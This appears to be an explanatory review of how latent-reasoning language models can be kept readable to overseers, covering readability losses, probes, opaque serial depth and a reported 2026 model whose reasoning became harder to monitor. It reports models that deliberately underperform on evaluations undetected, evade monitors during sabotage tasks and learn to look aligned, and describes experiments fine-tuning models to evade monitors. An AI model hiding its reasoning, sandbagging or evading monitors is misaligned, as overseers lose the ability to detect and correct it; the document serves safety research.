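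One argument for such training is that judging outputs has limits. Libon and colleagues point out that a capable model can learn to give responses that look aligned without adopting the intended behaviour. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* makes a similar argument but calls such training dangerous territory. Goodfire's *intentional design* proposes guiding a model's training by understanding what it is learning. Internal signals can also be cheap. Prasad and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that using a large language model with web search would have cost about $344,000.

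Byrnes accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models but thinks another design might avoid it. People seem to feel compassion when they merely believe that a friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to beliefs. In Byrnes's account, this reward changes what people want, while other learning processes shape their beliefs. If an AI system kept these processes separate, the reward wouldn't directly distort the beliefs that the reader examines. Byrnes adds in a correction that a hidden form of deception could still arise by chance, and the reward would then reinforce it.

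Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule would also forbid readability losses, because they train a model on what a reader can recover. But the argument behind the rule is much weaker against a loss that rewards true reports, because hiding the designated fact increases that loss. The stronger objection to readability losses is that a reader used in training is no longer an independent test. Keeping some readers out of training for later audits partly solves this. Keeping some facts out would help less, because RECAP made only the designated facts easier to decode.

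A model trained against repeatedly updated probes might eventually stop storing the content in any form that such probes can read. Libon and colleagues' results with fresh probes are evidence that this didn't happen in their experiments, but they don't show what would happen under stronger optimization.

### Which designs have faced the pressure

The direct tests of rewards based on readers all use ordinary models that write text. They show that probe-based rewards can improve behaviour, but they don't test whether training with a readability loss first makes evasion harder. RECAP has been tested against later training and altered explanations, but not against a reward that depends on its probes. Shapiro's looped models have been tested only against later training, with mixed results.

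The main experiments on decoder losses such as SIM-CoT, SELR and CALR, and on vocabulary targets such as MUX, measure accuracy, readability or use of the latents. They don't reward the model based on the reader's output. Discrete Latent Reasoning does include such a reward, but Wei, Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether that version relies on its latents.

A direct test would train two latent reasoning models, one with a readability loss and one without, on problems that sometimes leak the answer, then reward both for correct answers and for reports that don't mention the leak. A reader not used in training could measure whether the leak was still decodable from the latents. Swapping latents between problems would show whether each model still used the reasoning it displayed.

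## Do these methods work beyond small models and arithmetic?

Researchers have trained models with up to 27 billion parameters to keep latents readable, and have moved beyond arithmetic to logic puzzles, science questions and images. For each method, the table gives the largest model and the tasks researchers have tried at any model size.

| Method | Largest model | Tasks | Latents | Source of the targets |
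|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence vectors | GPT-2 | arithmetic, commonsense, logic, block-stacking | one per sentence | written solutions |
| RECAP | Pythia-160M | ordinary text | none (reads ordinary hidden states) | words in the text |
| Step target for each loop | Qwen2.5-0.5B | following a table of rules | up to 12 loops in training | the rules themselves |
| Ouro | 2.6B | ordinary text | 4 loops | the next word |
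| Huginn | 3.5B | ordinary text | about 32 passes | the next word |
| CALR | Qwen3-VL-4B | arithmetic | 32 | written solutions |
| SELR | 7B vision-language model | images, arithmetic | 3 for images, 6 for arithmetic | written solutions |
| Latent-SLT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, science | one per two or three tokens | written solutions |
| SIM-CoT | Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic, commonsense | up to 16 vectors on GPT-2, fewer at 8B | written solutions |
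| MUX | Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic, a sign puzzle | one per stretch of the solution | written solutions, reachable sums |
| CoLT (latent thoughts) | Qwen3-VL-8B | images | 3 | written solutions |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | Qwen3-VL-8B | arithmetic, competition mathematics | 6 or 7 codes on GSM8K | written solutions |
| Steerling-8B | 8B | ordinary text | none (reads ordinary hidden states) | automatic concept labels |
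| A\*-Thought-V2 | Qwen3.6-27B | competition mathematics, science | one per replaced step | written solutions |

The most careful tests of readability used some of the smallest models. Chen and colleagues fitted new readers to GPT-2, and Dingeto fitted new probes to Pythia-160M. At 8 billion parameters and above, the results mostly concern accuracy, as with SIM-CoT's gains at all four sizes. Most of the test problems have a short answer that a program can check. Writing software or working through long documents would need much longer chains of reasoning.

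### Step targets outside mathematics

Most of these methods need a written solution for every training problem. GPT-4 wrote the 385,000 solutions in GSM8k-Aug, and much smaller models then learned from them. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to write the solutions. The developer could use the model's own written reasoning as the target, but the latents would then learn to reproduce its errors and omissions.

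The solutions also have to divide into steps. Zhao and colleagues could do this for images because every solution in SELR's training data has the same three parts. But the reasoning part is often several sentences long, whereas a step in GSM8k-Aug is a single equation. The decoded reasoning scored about 11 on BLEU-4, a measure of matching phrases, compared with 19–20 for the decoded summaries.

SELR's decoded text was also less consistent with its answers on questions from outside its training dataset. The average consistency score that GPT-4o gave the single-stage version fell from 0.45 on held-out questions from the training dataset to 0.21 on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, even though the SELR model answered 65% of the MathVista questions correctly.

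As with ECQA's explanations, writing out the reasoning in Zhao and colleagues' image data makes a model less accurate. Fine-tuning the original model to write out all three parts lowered its average score from 62.9% to 61.3%, which they attribute to a rigid format that forces long responses to simple questions. But training latents to decode to the same text gave better accuracy than training them on answers alone. Screening out data because writing it out lowers accuracy can therefore reject useful targets for latents.

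Harder tasks also vary more in how many steps they take. Zhao and colleagues tried to train SELR to decide when to stop reasoning, but found this so difficult that they fixed the number of latents in advance. Shapiro's looped model had similar trouble choosing its number of loops.

### Equations and sentences in KaVa

Even in arithmetic, latents can become harder to read when the written solutions use sentences. In *KAVA*, Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025) trained models on two versions of GSM8k-Aug, one with only equations and one with GPT-4's full sentences, which made the solutions considerably longer.

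Their method, KaVa, gives every latent a target but doesn't reward readability. As a transformer reads text, each layer stores a key and a value for every position in a memory called the KV cache. Later positions use the keys to decide which values to take in. KaVa runs the model on the written solution, then shrinks the resulting cache to 24 entries. It does this separately for each attention head (one of several lookups that a layer makes in parallel), keeping entries that matter to the answer and aren't too similar to one another. The model then has to produce 24 latents whose keys $K_s$ and values $V_s$ match the smaller cache, $\tilde K_t$ and $\tilde V_t$:

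$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KV}} = \frac{1}{2M}\Big( \lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde K_t] - K_s \rVert_p^p + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde V_t] - V_s \rVert_p^p \Big), \qquad M = 24$$

Here $p$ is 1 or 2, depending on the experiment, and sg is the stop-gradient. KaVa adds this term to CODI's loss. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K:

| Model | Training solutions | No reasoning | CODI | KaVa | Written reasoning |
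|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | equations | 31.5% | 37.5% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | sentences | 31.5% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | equations | 30.9% | 55.6% | 56.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sentences | 33.1% | 49.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | equations | 41.7% | 61.0% | 65.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | sentences | 41.7% | 55.9% | 60.0% | 68.4% |

On the 1B model, KaVa lost less than a point of accuracy when trained on reasoning written in sentences instead of equations, and it still scored higher than the model that writes out its reasoning. CODI lost 5.9 points on the 1B model, and on the 0.5B model it scored well below the model that answers without reasoning. On the 3B model, the two methods lost about the same amount.

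Training on sentences instead of equations reduced the readability of KaVa's latents much more than its accuracy. In one problem, two televisions cost $650 each before a 25% discount. After training on equations, the top logit-lens tokens of the first six latents spell out "650\*2=1300", and the discount of 325 appears in a later latent. After training on sentences, the top token is a dollar sign for eight latents in a row, and the only number among the top three tokens of the published latents is 0. The model gave the correct answer, 975, in both cases.

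Kuzina and colleagues suggest that this comes from the way KaVa shrinks the cache. A short solution mostly fits into 24 entries, so a latent can correspond to one token. When a solution is too long to fit, each head keeps different entries, so one latent's target can combine pieces of several tokens. If that is right, a decoder loss on whole sentences might avoid the problem. A trained decoder might also recover more from these latents than the logit lens, which lists only single tokens. However, SIM-CoT's decoder collapsed to stock phrases when Ferreira and colleagues trained it on commonsense explanations. KaVa's accuracy was also a poor indicator that its latents had become harder to read.

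### How many facts fit in one state

A developer without step-by-step targets could instead choose individual facts to keep decodable, as RECAP does. These facts share limited space in the hidden state, and keeping 512 words decodable raised Pythia-160M's perplexity by 15–22%. If each fact has its own direction at right angles to the others, 512 facts take up two thirds of that model's 768 dimensions, but would take up one eighth of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B.

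A list with more facts than dimensions needs directions that overlap. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $m$ other facts are present at equal strength, a probe for one fact therefore picks up interference of roughly

$$\sqrt{m/d}$$

relative to its own signal. With 20 other facts present, this is 0.16 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate depends on how many facts are present together, not on how many are on the list. That is probably why Steerling-8B could train on more than 33,000 named concepts, since few of them apply to any short stretch of text. Larger models may therefore be able to keep more facts readable at a lower cost, but Dingeto's experiments on ordinary text used only the 160M model.

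### Reinforcement learning without a trace

Companies also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, without giving them written solutions to imitate. A model trained this way may learn methods that aren't in any reference trace. A SIM-CoT decoder trained on the usual solutions would either penalize these methods or output the usual steps instead.

Latents may drift further from human reasoning than text does during such training. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradients can't pass through a model's choice of a word. Reinforcement learning therefore searches mostly among texts that resemble what the model learned to write in pretraining. When a model reasons in latents, gradients from the error in the answer can pass back through each vector and shift it in whatever direction helps the next step, even if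 the result doesn't correspond to anything in words.

Two approaches in the table can work without a reference trace at this stage. Discrete Latent Reasoning rewards useful decoded text, and Hwang and colleagues re-encode each vector through a sentence. A good test of either approach would fit new readers before and after reinforcement learning, on problems where the best method differs from the usual written solution.

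### Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reported that an anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth, the repetition of layers that Huginn and Ouro also use.

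Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) collected other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

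OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that OpenAI didn't define the limit.

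People disagree about whether the loops caused the decline. Pachocki, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, calls this kind of monitoring fragile and says it is getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and at the time a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models. Later research gives this view some support. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

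Neither finding rules out that the loops contribute. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions OpenAI's explanation, and Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth could be a significant factor. They also note that the depth of open models has increased little since GPT-4. If the same is true of OpenAI's earlier models, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still fit Pachocki's description. A direct test would compare versions of Astra with different numbers of loops, as Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang did with Ouro.

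It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained any of Astra's looped states to be readable. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data filtering and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention recurrent depth or a readability loss. Steerling-8B is the closest example in the table of a large model whose developer disclosed training it with a readability loss, but it isn't a latent reasoning model.

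### Counting opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind give a way to make claims about depth precise. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read. To measure it, they break the model into simple operations on at most two numbers each and count operations that can run in parallel as one step. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one number is left.

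Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products (two) and applies the function (one). The output needs one step to multiply and two to add:

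$$(1+1) + (1+2+1) + (1+2) = 9$$

For the Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds from 4,490 with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ dimensions and a sequence of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

One pass through a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 tokens, has a depth of $32 \times (48+17+17) = 2{,}624$. Written reasoning doesn't add to this depth, because the count restarts at each readable word. For Coconut-style latents, Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of latents, so six latents would raise this model's depth to 15,744. They found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, so even six latents would put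 an 8B model near the top of the range for those models.

A looped model's total depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. The number of latents can be a misleading measure of depth. KaVa, for example, computes its 24 latents in parallel and refines them three times, so only the three rounds happen in sequence.

### Whether readable latents should count

The measured depth depends heavily on whether a model's intermediate states count as readable. *DiffusionGemma* generates text by revising a whole block at once over as many as 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 if its intermediate states are opaque, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If the states are readable, the depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure. A readability loss could therefore greatly reduce the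 measured depth, if the latents it produces count as readable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a latent state is readable. Researchers can test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, including questions chosen to expose gaps. They can also check whether training optimized the state to imitate human text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Coconut's latents qualify, since a logit lens might decode them.

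Sheffield and colleagues set a stricter rule. An output counts only if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. The model's developers also can't add new kinds of output, train it to use words as a code for something else, or pass gradients through the output. Continuous latents fail this test however well a decoder reads them. Mixtures of word embeddings also fail, because they don't appear in pretraining. The rule may be too strict for soft thinking, because Wu, Lu and colleagues found that models mostly act on the highest-weighted word in the mixture.

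The stricter rule is still the safer default, because a decoder trained on designated content can miss other information in the latent, and the best evidence that models use the decoded content comes from arithmetic. Developers can also apply the rule before training, while they are still choosing an architecture. However, they get no credit for training with a readability loss, since a model with readable loops counts as having the same depth as one with opaque loops.

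Depth also doesn't reflect some changes that matter to an overseer. Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable even if it becomes garbled during training. Depth also stays the same if deeply recurrent models switch from exchanging text to exchanging latents.

### What companies could disclose

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the figures through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel, possibly without seeing the architecture. Companies could also, or instead, report whether a new method improves models' performance without written reasoning unusually fast compared with their overall performance.

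Companies would also share evidence about how well they can monitor their models, and let outside experts check it and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. They would publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how they would trade performance against monitorability. Redwood Research acknowledges that this would mean sharing some intellectual property.

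These tests could provide evidence about readability losses that depth can't. In one proposed experiment, a model has an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a monitor tries to catch it doing the side task. Testers first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. For a latent reasoning model, the monitor could read decoded latents as well as text. Developers could run the experiment on two large models that differ only in whether training included a readability loss, and compare how often each completes the side task undetected.
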